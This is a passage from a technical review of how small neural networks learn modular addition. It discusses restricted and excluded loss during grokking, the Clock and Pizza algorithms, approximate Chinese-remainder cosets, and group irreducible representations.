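The strongest frequencies matter more than random ones at every size, which supports the algorithm. But the test becomes easy when a network keeps many frequencies. A random 12 of the 15 give 90% accuracy on average, so a high score at that point is weak evidence of which frequencies the network relies on. These networks also use their frequencies less selectively than the main network does, needing about seven of the 15 to recover 95% of their full accuracy.

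Waves in a + b - c explain only 57% of the variation in these networks' logits, yet the fitted formula classifies every unseen pair correctly. This accuracy proves little, because the formula peaks at the right answer whenever its coefficients are positive. The right answer's average lead is more informative, at between 6.1 and 6.8 under the formula and about 5 in the full network, so the unexplained 43% does not seem to help.

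The unexplained parts of different networks have a correlation of 0.235, which *Grokking Can Be Steered* treats as little evidence of a second shared computation. The correlation is weak but unlikely to be chance, since it covers nearly 30,000 logits. The networks share the same training pairs, which may account for some of it. The preprint's training details still contain placeholder numbers, so all these figures are provisional.

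Removing a wave from the input cleanly tests a task only if no other task uses that wave. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, trained networks on several operations at once. Addition and subtraction used the same frequencies, but addition and multiplication mixed their frequencies in the same embedding dimensions, which makes targeted interventions harder. A training penalty that favours few waves within each group of dimensions separated addition from multiplication.

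## Restricted and excluded loss during training

Ablating the finished network can't show when its Fourier components formed, so Nanda and colleagues edited the logits of copies of the main network saved throughout training. They wanted progress measures that precede the sudden change and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key-frequency components of the logits, and excluded loss is the loss after removing only those components.

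### Computing the two losses

A researcher repeats the same four steps for every saved copy.

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs. Each of the 113 answers then has its own 113 × 113 table of logits, with one entry per pair.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each table, which rewrites it as a sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b.
3. For restricted loss, set everything to zero except the constant and the waves cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. For excluded loss, set only those waves to zero.
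4. Transform back to logits and compute the cross-entropy loss.

Excluded loss is measured on the training pairs. The network answers these correctly from early in training, so excluded loss indicates how much it relies on waves to do so. A memorizing solution should spread across all 12,769 components, so removing a few should barely affect it. For example, if a lookup table gave the right answer a lead of 20, the removal would reduce that lead by about 0.5 and raise the loss from 2.3 × 10^-7 to about 3.9 × 10^-7. A network that adds with waves would lose its whole lead.

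Nanda and colleagues don't specify which data they used to compute restricted loss. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, computed it on all pairs and again on only the training pairs, using code he attributes mostly to Nanda, and got identical curves. He describes excluded loss as computed on the whole dataset, but his code uses only the training pairs, as Nanda and colleagues do.

### Ten, twenty or forty components

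The paper gives two different counts of the components that the edit keeps. Its definition of restricted loss keeps 20 terms plus the constant, while its ablation of the finished network removes all but 40 components. Five frequencies, each with one cosine and one sine of a + b, would give only ten.

The basis elements are products of waves. By the angle-addition formulas, the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b) involve four of these products at each of the five frequencies, which gives the count of 20. The count of 40 probably also includes the four waves in a single input, cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), for eight components per frequency. Balcells lists these eight, but the paper doesn't explain its count.

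Balcells' code keeps only the ten waves in a + b. An edit that keeps all 20 products unchanged also lets through waves in a - b, because the four products at each frequency can form them. An edit that keeps 40 components also lets through parts that depend on one input alone.

On the finished network, the ten-wave edit has a loss of 1.05 × 10^-9, compared with 7.24 × 10^-8 for the paper's 40 components. The extra components can't account for the whole difference, because the paper's fitted formula contains only waves in a + b and still has a loss of 4.7 × 10^-8. Restricted losses can therefore be compared within one implementation, but not necessarily between implementations.

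### How the algorithm can change while the training loss stays flat

Suppose all wrong answers have equal logits, and the right answer's lead over them on the training pairs comes partly from memorization and partly from waves. The table shows three ways to reach a lead of 16. It ignores the small trace that memorized answers leave in the waves.

| Lead from memorization | Lead from waves | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
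|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 4.73 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 16 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 4.73 | 1.3 × 10^-5 |

The training loss is the same in every row, although the first network has only memorized the training examples and the last relies only on the addition algorithm. The change appears in the restricted and excluded losses.

Nanda and colleagues found a similar changeover in the main network and divided its training into three phases, followed by a stable period up to epoch 40,000.

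| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

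The second phase is the most informative. For 8,000 epochs the usual training curves barely change, while excluded loss climbs because the network relies more and more on the key frequencies to answer its training pairs. This is strong evidence against the idea that training is a random search that eventually finds a solution that generalizes. Nanda and colleagues attribute the third phase to weight decay. Once the key frequencies are enough to solve the task, the memorized answers make the weights larger but barely reduce the loss, so weight decay removes them.

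The weights fit this account. Balcells found that around epoch 1,000, when the network had memorized the training pairs, the sum of squared weights was about 3.5 times its value after grokking. Wave-based addition therefore incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than memorization.

Nanda and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient from the strengths of a matrix's Fourier components. It equals the average difference between pairs of strengths divided by twice the mean strength. If five of 56 frequencies had equal strength and the others had none, the coefficient would be 1 - 5/56, or 0.91. In the other networks that generalized with weight decay, the final values for W_L range from 0.68 to 0.91. Because the coefficient rises sharply only during cleanup, it mainly tracks the removal of clutter from the weights and gives less warning of generalization than excluded loss does.

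In Balcells' notebook, two of the key frequencies already appear as small peaks in the embedding after 200 epochs, and all five are visible by epoch 7,000. Removing the key frequencies from the logits does little harm while the peaks are small, so a small peak doesn't mean that the network uses the frequency. The attention heads start to weight the two inputs equally, on average, only around epochs 9,000 to 10,000.

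The waves in a + b also explain a large share of the logits' variance earlier in training than they do of the neurons' variance. Balcells reports Nanda's conjecture that the network learns its steps in reverse order, because the output weights can extract a weak signal even from random neurons, while the neurons get little useful training signal until the output weights make sense. The curves do not establish this order, because each logit combines many neurons whose unwanted terms cancel. The waves would therefore explain more of the logits' variance than of the neurons' even if both were learned together.

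The four networks with other random starting weights went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing at about epoch 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times. Excluded loss also rose gradually before grokking in the two-layer network that Nanda and colleagues plotted.

### Training without weight decay

As a control, Nanda and colleagues trained the same network without weight decay. It never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise. They conclude that it probably never formed the circuit for the Fourier algorithm.

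The control rules out one trivial explanation, that excluded loss rises in any network that keeps training after it has memorized its data. But the plot shows a single run, which Nanda and colleagues describe as typical. A network that never generalizes also has no settled key frequencies to remove, and they don't explain how they chose the frequencies for this run. The result would be most convincing if the loss did not rise whichever frequency was removed.

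They also varied the weight decay and concluded that stronger decay makes grokking faster. The epoch counts in their text imply the opposite, with about 3,000 at a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0. They probably swapped the two counts, since the caption of the corresponding plot repeats their conclusion.

### What restricted loss gains from averaging

Restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before test loss does. Part of this early fall comes from the edit used to compute restricted loss, so the fall alone doesn't show that the network can already add and that its ability is merely hidden.

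Like the neuron ablations in the previous section, the edit averages the logits over all 113 pairs with the same sum. It also discards all but the key frequencies.

In the middle row of the table above, the waves still give the right answer a lead of 8 on unseen pairs, but the memorizing part of the network adds what amounts to noise. Suppose this noise is independent across logits, with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of 112 such values is typically around 12 or 13, so the right answer comes first on only about one unseen pair in five, and the average loss is worse than that of uniform guessing. Averaging over the 113 pairs with the same sum reduces the standard deviation to 0.47, and keeping only the five key frequencies reduces it to about 0.15. The right answer then comes first on every pair, and the restricted loss is about 0.04.

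A running network can't do this averaging, because it receives one pair at a time and has no access to its logits on the other 112 pairs. Restricted loss therefore measures how strong a pattern someone with the whole table could extract, and it can be low while the network gets most unseen pairs wrong. In Balcells' notebook, test loss was 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the ten-wave restricted loss during grokking, and about 230 times as large afterwards.

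Averaging also picks up memorized answers. The lookup table in the previous section has a restricted loss slightly below that of uniform guessing, so memorization alone could cause a small early fall in restricted loss, but not a fall of several orders of magnitude.

The same argument explains why Balcells' two curves, restricted loss on the training pairs and on the whole table, coincide. The ten-wave edit gives every pair with the same sum the same loss, and the training set contains about 34 of the 113 pairs for each sum, so its average loss has to be close to the average over the whole table. Even a pure lookup table would produce matching curves. The match therefore doesn't support Balcells' conclusion that the waves serve only the general solution. He reasons that restricted loss would be lower on the training pairs if the waves helped with memorization.

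Excluded loss also removes a component calculated from the whole table, including the held-out pairs. But it cannot make a network look better than it is by averaging away noise, because it leaves the rest of each pair's logits unchanged. Its rise is therefore better evidence of an early changeover than the fall in restricted loss.

A researcher could also avoid the averaging by filtering each pair separately. The filter would take the Fourier transform over the 113 possible answers to one pair and keep only the five key waves in c, which is close to keeping the ten directions u_k and v_k in the neurons. In the example, it would reduce the noise from 5 to about 1.5. If the resulting loss also fell early, the logits for each single input would contain the information needed to answer, whereas the existing restricted loss shows only that this information is present across the table.

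### Choosing the frequencies in hindsight

Both measures need a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues take from W_L in the finished network. The curves can therefore be computed only after training. They show when the network began to use the frequencies in its final solution, but they would miss any frequency that it used for a while and later dropped.

Nanda and colleagues also took the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies, which partly solves this problem. This version requires no knowledge of the final network, but it still assumes that the solution consists of waves in a + b, which they learned from the finished weights.

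The maximum over single frequencies is also less sensitive, because the remaining frequencies can make up for the missing one. In the finished network, Balcells found that removing the contribution of one frequency's group of neurons raised the loss to between 0.0002 (frequency 14) and 0.024 (frequency 52). Removing all the key frequencies at once raises the loss above that of uniform guessing. The maximum would therefore start from a similar level but rise much less.

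Restricted loss can be computed without a list of key frequencies by keeping all 56 frequencies. The edit then only averages over input pairs with the same sum. This removes less of the noise than keeping only the key frequencies, and a lookup table would have a larger effect on the loss.

### Why the measures did not predict the timing

Nanda and colleagues say that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the sudden change will happen. Their measures show a buildup before the change, but not how much buildup the change requires. For example, the five runs all finished memorizing at about the same epoch but generalized at different times.

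Restricted loss is also not entirely smooth. Its curve bends when grokking begins, so some of its change coincides with the event it is supposed to precede. Predicting grokking would require fixing a rule in advance, such as a level of excluded loss at which test loss starts to fall, and checking it on new training runs, but the paper proposes no such rule.

### Looking at features as well as losses

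*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* deals with some of these problems by measuring the hidden neurons directly. Its Fourier fraction is the share of the neurons' variation, over all input pairs, that depends only on a + b. This measure covers all frequencies, so it doesn't require a list of them. The preprint also trains a separate output layer on the neuron activations for the training pairs and tests it on the held-out pairs. This layer never becomes part of the network. It predicts the answer for each held-out pair from that pair's activations alone, so it doesn't average over pairs as restricted loss does.

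The preprint's main experiment uses 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on addition modulo 31 with updates of fixed length. Before starting these runs, the researchers chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000. Throughout the window, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The refit reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs over 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the neurons held usable information about unseen pairs before the network used it.

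The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over the same window. This rise is larger than it looks, because an ideal ReLU neuron reaches only about 0.11 and, according to the preprint, even an optimal network with squaring neurons reaches only 0.4. The fraction can also rise because other activity shrinks, which is one reason the preprint pairs it with the refit. The plateau in these networks differs from the main network's because their training loss stays clearly positive, while the main network's is close to zero after memorization.

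Another approach is to score how well the phases of each neuron's input and output weights align. Chryseis Liu (2026), in *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, tested several such scores on a 512-neuron ReLU network trained on addition modulo 23. The main score takes the cosine of each neuron's misalignment at each frequency, scales it by the size of the weights involved and adds up the results. It peaked at epoch 9,400 and then declined. Accuracy on unseen pairs passed 95% shortly after the peak, at epoch 10,400.

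This is weak evidence of an early warning, because it comes from one main run and simple measures of size did as well or better. Over the whole run, the size of the weights correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 0.85 for the alignment score. A version of the score that removes the effect of size was close to its maximum long before grokking. When Chryseis Liu added this version to a regression that already contained the size measures, the explained variance rose only from 93.5% to 94.2%, and the coefficient on alignment was slightly negative. The post concludes that alignment is useful to measure but does not yet explain grokking.

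The post also shows that such a score can easily mislead. Averaging the phases of all neurons at one frequency made some cases look well aligned when the individual neurons were not. The phases must be spread around the circle for the neurons' unwanted terms to cancel, so their average is close to zero and its direction means little. The choice of coordinates also mattered, since two ways of pairing up the Fourier coefficients gave versions of the main score with a correlation of -0.99.

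*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) starts from a theorem by Tian about repulsion between the features of a two-layer network. The theorem doesn't specify when the effect becomes visible during training, so Xu looked for it in networks with 2,048 hidden neurons, trained on 2,016 pairs from the addition table modulo 71. Xu reports that the theorem holds for different activation functions and tests a candidate quantity for tracking the effect.

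These studies observe training without changing it, so they can't show that a measure captures a cause of generalization. Dalal and colleagues did intervene on one measured property, the sparsity that the Gini coefficient describes. They added a training penalty that favours few waves in the embedding and output weights, and their networks skipped the grokking delay and trained up to three times as fast. This is better evidence that Fourier sparsity helps networks generalize than a Gini curve that rises with accuracy, although a penalty chosen with the finished algorithm in mind also builds some knowledge of the solution into training.

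## Different computations that use the same frequencies

Restricted and excluded loss measure how much a network relies on its key frequencies, but networks can use the same frequencies to add in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on 80% of the addition table modulo 59. One had ordinary learned attention. The other had constant attention weights, so its heads could add the two inputs but not multiply them. Both learned circular embeddings and answered every pair correctly, but the constant-attention network used an algorithm that nobody had described before.

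### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock adds two angles, whereas the Pizza averages two points.

1. For each key frequency k, the embedding places a and b on a circle at the angles w_k a and w_k b, as in the Clock.
2. The attention heads average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at the angle w_k(a+b)/2 or directly opposite it, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|.
3. The neurons double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance. Opposite directions have the same doubled angle, so it no longer matters on which side of the centre the midpoint fell.
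4. The output weights give each answer c the score |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b-c)), and the network adds these scores over its key frequencies.

The name "Pizza" comes from step 2. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices, so the 59 possible answers divide the circle into 118 slices.

For 100 + 30 modulo 113 at frequency 14, the two points are at 140.2 and 258.1 degrees. Their midpoint is at 199.1 degrees, 0.516 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 17. The answer 17 therefore scores 0.516 at this frequency, compared with 1 under the Clock algorithm.

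Step 3 requires only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons produce by setting negative inputs to zero. Zhong and colleagues traced this step in the weights of a network without attention. For one of the network's circles, the combined output of 44 neurons was almost exactly a wave at twice the angle.

The Pizza algorithm is weak when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre whatever the sum is. Using several frequencies helps, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. If a Pizza network used the main network's five frequencies, two numbers that differ by 8 would produce a wave of height 0.07 at frequency 35, but waves of height 1.00, 0.95, 1.00 and 0.54 at frequencies 14, 41, 42 and 52.

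Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at particular values of a - b. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The network with learned attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a - b. The paper also reports 99.7% for the constant-attention network's three main circles, which may be higher than 91.4% because that edit removed less of the embedding.

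The constant-attention network has three more circles, at double the main frequencies, that Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. They work best for the input pairs that the main circles handle worst. Yip and colleagues found that the second-strongest waves in their network's neurons compensate in the same way.

### Two measurements that separate the algorithms

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over many triples (a, b, c). It equals 100% in a network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings. For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the cosine similarity for a triple is cos(w_k(a-b)), which averages to zero.

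Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on a - b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same a - b, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. A value of 0 means the logit depends only on a - b, as in the Pizza formula. A value near 1 means a - b has little effect on the logit.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
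|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Learned attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues regard a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and a higher value as typical of the Clock. When this measure conflicts with gradient symmetricity, they use distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

Both measures have limitations. Constant attention almost guarantees a high gradient symmetricity because the heads pass on the sum of the embeddings, so the score is informative mainly for networks that could have multiplied the embeddings instead. Distance irrelevance measures what the variation in the correct logit depends on, but not how large that variation is. In an ideal Clock, the correct logit is the same for every input, so there is no variation. A network with almost constant correct logits could therefore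 have a low score if the little variation left followed a - b.

### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues defined an attention rate that blends the two designs. At a rate of 0, every attention weight is constant; at 1, the network uses its learned weights; and in between, it uses a mixture. They trained many networks with 128-dimensional embeddings at rates spread between 0 and 1. Low rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks, with a clear transition between them.

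In a second set of runs, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. As the networks got wider, the transition moved to higher attention rates along an almost straight boundary. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

A network with learned attention doesn't always use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found a Pizza after several tries at width 1024 with an attention rate of 1. It had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a network with full attention and later faded.

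A network could also use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. Nanda and colleagues' main network may partly do this, since its heads supply products at only two of its five key frequencies.

In this comparison, Zhong and colleagues analysed only networks whose leading embedding components were close to pure waves, which made up 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and they left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

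### Applying the earlier checks to a Pizza network

The Pizza formula looks unlike the Clock formula, but most of it is a Clock. The Fourier series of the absolute cosine gives

|cos(w(a-b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos(w(a-b)) - (4/15π) cos(2w(a-b)) + ...

Multiplying by cos(w(a+b-c)) and turning the product of cosines into a sum gives the logit as a list of simple waves.

| Wave in the logit for c | Strength | Share of the variance |
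|---|---|---|
| cos(w(a+b-c)) | 2/π = 0.637 | 81% |
| cos(w(2a-c)) | 2/(3π) = 0.212 | 9% |
| cos(w(2b-c)) | 2/(3π) = 0.212 | 9% |
| All others | 0.042 or less each | 1% |

The largest wave is exactly the Clock's, with a constant height. The next two are each a third as strong. They raise the logits of the answers 2a and 2b, where the squaring neurons of He and colleagues also have false peaks.

A Pizza network therefore passes the checks based only on frequencies. Its embedding and neuron-logit map are sparse in the Fourier basis, and it can have the same key frequencies as a Clock network.

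The Pizza network should also have a good restricted loss. Zhong and colleagues do not report this loss for their networks, but we can predict it from the formula. The ten-wave edit keeps the first row of the table and discards the rest, since the other waves do not depend on a + b alone. This turns the Pizza into a Clock of constant height, which removes the weak spots. The restricted loss should be lower than the network's own loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so averaging the logits over pairs with the same sum cannot raise the average loss.

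This is another possible reason why Nanda and colleagues' edits lowered the main network's loss. Waves in 2a - c and 2b - c help pairs whose numbers are close on the circle and hurt pairs whose numbers are opposite, as the harmful noise in those edits would. Some of that noise could be left over from a Pizza algorithm.

Excluded loss doesn't distinguish the algorithms either. Removing the waves in a + b from a Pizza network leaves the right answer with an average score of zero, while the answers 2a and 2b keep positive average scores. This would raise the loss above that of uniform guessing, but random leftover logits also do this.

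Researchers can distinguish the two formulas by how well each fits the logits, provided they try both. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared each formula with all the logits. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a moderately good match.

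### Even heights without multiplication

The Clock formula fits the main network's logits too well for the network to be using the exact Pizza algorithm. But the fit doesn't show that the network multiplies, because a network that only adds can also produce waves of nearly constant height.

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to all the logits of a constant-attention network, without isolating any circles. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%, although the network had no way to multiply in its attention heads. When they kept only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

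The doubled frequencies explain the difference. Each neuron's second wave adds a multiple of -cos(w(a-b)) cos(w(a+b-c)) to the logits. This product equals minus half the sum of the waves in 2a - c and 2b - c, so it cancels the two unwanted waves in the table above. In the integral formulas of Yip and colleagues, a second wave 18% as strong as the first would cancel them completely. A wave of constant height would then explain about 99% of the variance.

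Zhong and colleagues' fits don't contradict this result, because isolating one circle removes the circle at double its frequency. The doubled circles also matter less in their network, where on their own they give the right answer for only 16.7% of pairs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such circles form early to help with opposite pairs, and that weight decay later prunes them. Their weight decay was 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01 with the same modulus and the same share of training data, which could explain why the second waves matter more in Yip and colleagues' network. Training runs that differed only in weight decay would test this explanation.

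A network can also produce even heights by using separate weights for the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained networks that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, and found very high distance irrelevance. In such a network, a neuron's phases for a and b can differ, and the height of its wave is proportional to |cos((w(a-b) + φ1 - φ2)/2)|. If the phase differences are spread evenly across neurons, the average height is 2/π for every value of a - b.

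| What reaches the neurons at one frequency | Height of the wave in a + b - c |
|---|---|
| A wave in a + b, already formed by the attention heads | Constant |
| A wave in a plus a wave in b, with equal phases | Proportional to \|cos(w(a-b)/2)\| |
| The same sum, plus a weaker wave at double the frequency | Nearly constant |
| A wave in a plus a wave in b, with phases that differ between neurons | Constant on average over the neurons |

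Zhong and colleagues define a Pizza by the pattern in its logits, whatever circuit produces that pattern. By that definition, Yip and colleagues' network is closer to a Clock, although its heads average two points as in the Pizza.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 14 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 are 3, 8 and 13. Only 8 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor.

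A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful divisors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie next to one another on the circle at some frequency. At frequency 14, neighbours differ by 8, so an approximate coset around 17 is 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. At frequency 35, neighbours differ by 42, and the corresponding set is 46, 88, 17, 59 and 101, which shares only 17 with the first.

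In the proposed algorithm, a network uses a few random frequencies, and for each one it has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets. Adding their outputs gives the highest total to the answer that scores high at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b is active only on an approximate coset that contains the right answer.

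The researchers first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has divisors. With a modulus of 66, networks did prefer frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that give no exact cosets, and neurons using the two kinds of frequency showed no meaningful difference in behaviour.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account more widely by replacing neurons with fitted waves in transformers and attention-free networks of one to four layers, under many training settings. Accuracy usually stayed at 100%. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b. These replacements support the claim that single-frequency waves are enough to describe the neurons, but they don't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, because the abstract algorithm allows either.

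The scheme is general, but it would fail for a lookup table, for instance, or for a network with one neuron per possible sum.

### How many frequencies networks learn

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies such an algorithm needs. They consider m random frequencies whose waves all have height 1. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm, provided that

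m > [2 ln n - 2 ln(2 - 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) - 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4, and six give at least a 90% chance of a lead above 0.6. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, so a modulus of 12,769 needs eight frequencies for an even chance.

The bound is loose. With equal heights, the main network's five frequencies give a lead of 2.41. The calculation assumes constant heights, as in the Clock, so it doesn't cover the weak pairs of a Pizza. It shows that a few frequencies are enough, but doesn't show that training will find so few. McCracken and colleagues note that a network can use a single frequency, but with a poor margin.

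Their experiments support logarithmic growth. They counted frequencies in Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks. The moduli differed by several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many divisors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely.

The network's design matters more than whether it is a Clock or a Pizza.

| Network | Modulus | Frequencies learned |
|---|---|---|
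| One layer of neurons without a trained embedding, He and colleagues | 23 | All 11 |
| Transformers with constant attention, Yip and colleagues | 59 | 3 to 5 in most networks |
| The main network and four others with different random starts, Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 3 to 5 |

McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trained embedding or a second layer of neurons makes a network switch from using all frequencies to using a few, and they say they don't know why. The switch is puzzling because the largest possible margin requires every frequency. In idealized networks with a fixed number of neurons, He and colleagues found that the right answer's lead was largest when the neurons covered all frequencies.

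### Where the dispute is real

An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claiming that Clock and Pizza networks perform the same computation in their neurons. They plot the inputs to all neurons of one frequency as a cloud with one point for each pair (a, b). They prove that the cloud is a flat disc, the same shape as the Pizza's midpoints, if each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b with equal phases. If the phases are independent, the cloud is a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock would need all the points to lie on a circle, which neurons of this kind cannot produce.

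Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one frequency group from each network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and both clouds were discs. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

The discs are good evidence that even a network with learned attention can mostly add at some frequencies. The general conclusion is less secure, because the proof assumes that the neurons receive only sums of waves, and it is disputed whether the heads also supply products. The paper that gives the proof reports that some first-layer neurons in its own networks with learned attention also receive a second-order wave, which it attributes to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

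Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and compared them using a measure of statistical difference that is zero for identical distributions. The networks with constant and learned attention were very close in where their neurons responded most strongly, with a difference of 0.034, though this was statistically significant. The difference was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which their table labels very strong, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. The two designs overlapped on both of these properties, so neither property can always be used to tell which design a single network has. The training settings, including weight decay, also differed from those of Zhong and colleagues.

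A network can have both a disc and low gradient symmetricity. The disc describes the neurons' inputs for the numbers the network actually receives, whereas gradients measure the network's response to small changes of the embedding in any direction, including changes that no input number would produce.

The dispute over frequencies and approximate cosets is mainly about names, since both sides agree that several waves together single out the answer. The dispute over the variables S_k in the frequency model is factual, because S_k always lies on a circle of fixed size in a Clock but changes length with a - b in a Pizza.

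In a network that uses frequency 35, the pairs (8, 0) and (4, 4) would distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. They have the same sum, so copying S_35 from (4, 4) into a run on (8, 0) should change nothing in a Clock but raise the wave from 7% to 100% of its full height in a Pizza. Repeating the swap on the neurons' inputs would show whether the heads had already formed the wave in a + b or the network added the two waves and evened out the heights later.

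## Group composition through irreducible representations

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both use waves, which suit modular addition because adding a number acts as a rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examines what similar networks learn when the task has a different structure. It proposes a single algorithm for composition in any finite group, with the Fourier multiplication algorithm as a special case.

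### Groups, representations and characters

A group is a set of elements with an associative operation that combines any two of them into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every other element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

The rotations that map a regular 113-sided polygon onto itself form the cyclic group C113. If we number them in order from 0 to 112, doing one rotation and then another corresponds to adding their numbers modulo 113. The main network's task is to learn this addition.

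The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5. Here ab means doing b first and then a, and the order matters. If a swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and b swaps those in places 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 2, but ba moves it to place 3.

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For example, each rearrangement of five objects has a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges the entries of a list in the same way. Because rearranging a list never changes its total, this representation splits into a one-dimensional part for the total and a four-dimensional part for the differences between entries. A representation that cannot be split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep.

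S5 has seven irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element, so it carries no information. The sign irrep assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and -1 to those that take an odd number. The four-dimensional part above is the standard irrep, and multiplying it by the sign gives another four-dimensional irrep. The last three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6.

Any function on a finite group can be written as a weighted sum of the matrix entries of its irreps, just as any function on C113 can be written as a weighted sum of waves. Each matrix entry is itself a function on the group, and these functions are orthogonal. The seven irreps of S5 have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 entries, which matches the group's 120 elements.

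The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. For the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place, and the standard character is one less.

| Rearrangement | How many | Standard | Sign | Standard × sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | -1 | -2 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
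| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | -1 | -1 | 1 |

### Each frequency is an irrep

For C113, every frequency k from 1 to 56 gives an irrep of 2 × 2 rotation matrices:

ρ_k(x) = [cos(w_k x), -sin(w_k x); sin(w_k x), cos(w_k x)], with the semicolon separating the rows.

Multiplying ρ_k(a) by ρ_k(b) produces the angle-addition formulas as the entries of the result. The inverse of c is the rotation back by the angle of c, so the trace of all three matrices together is

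tr(ρ_k(a)ρ_k(b)ρ_k(c⁻¹)) = 2cos(w_k(a+b-c)).

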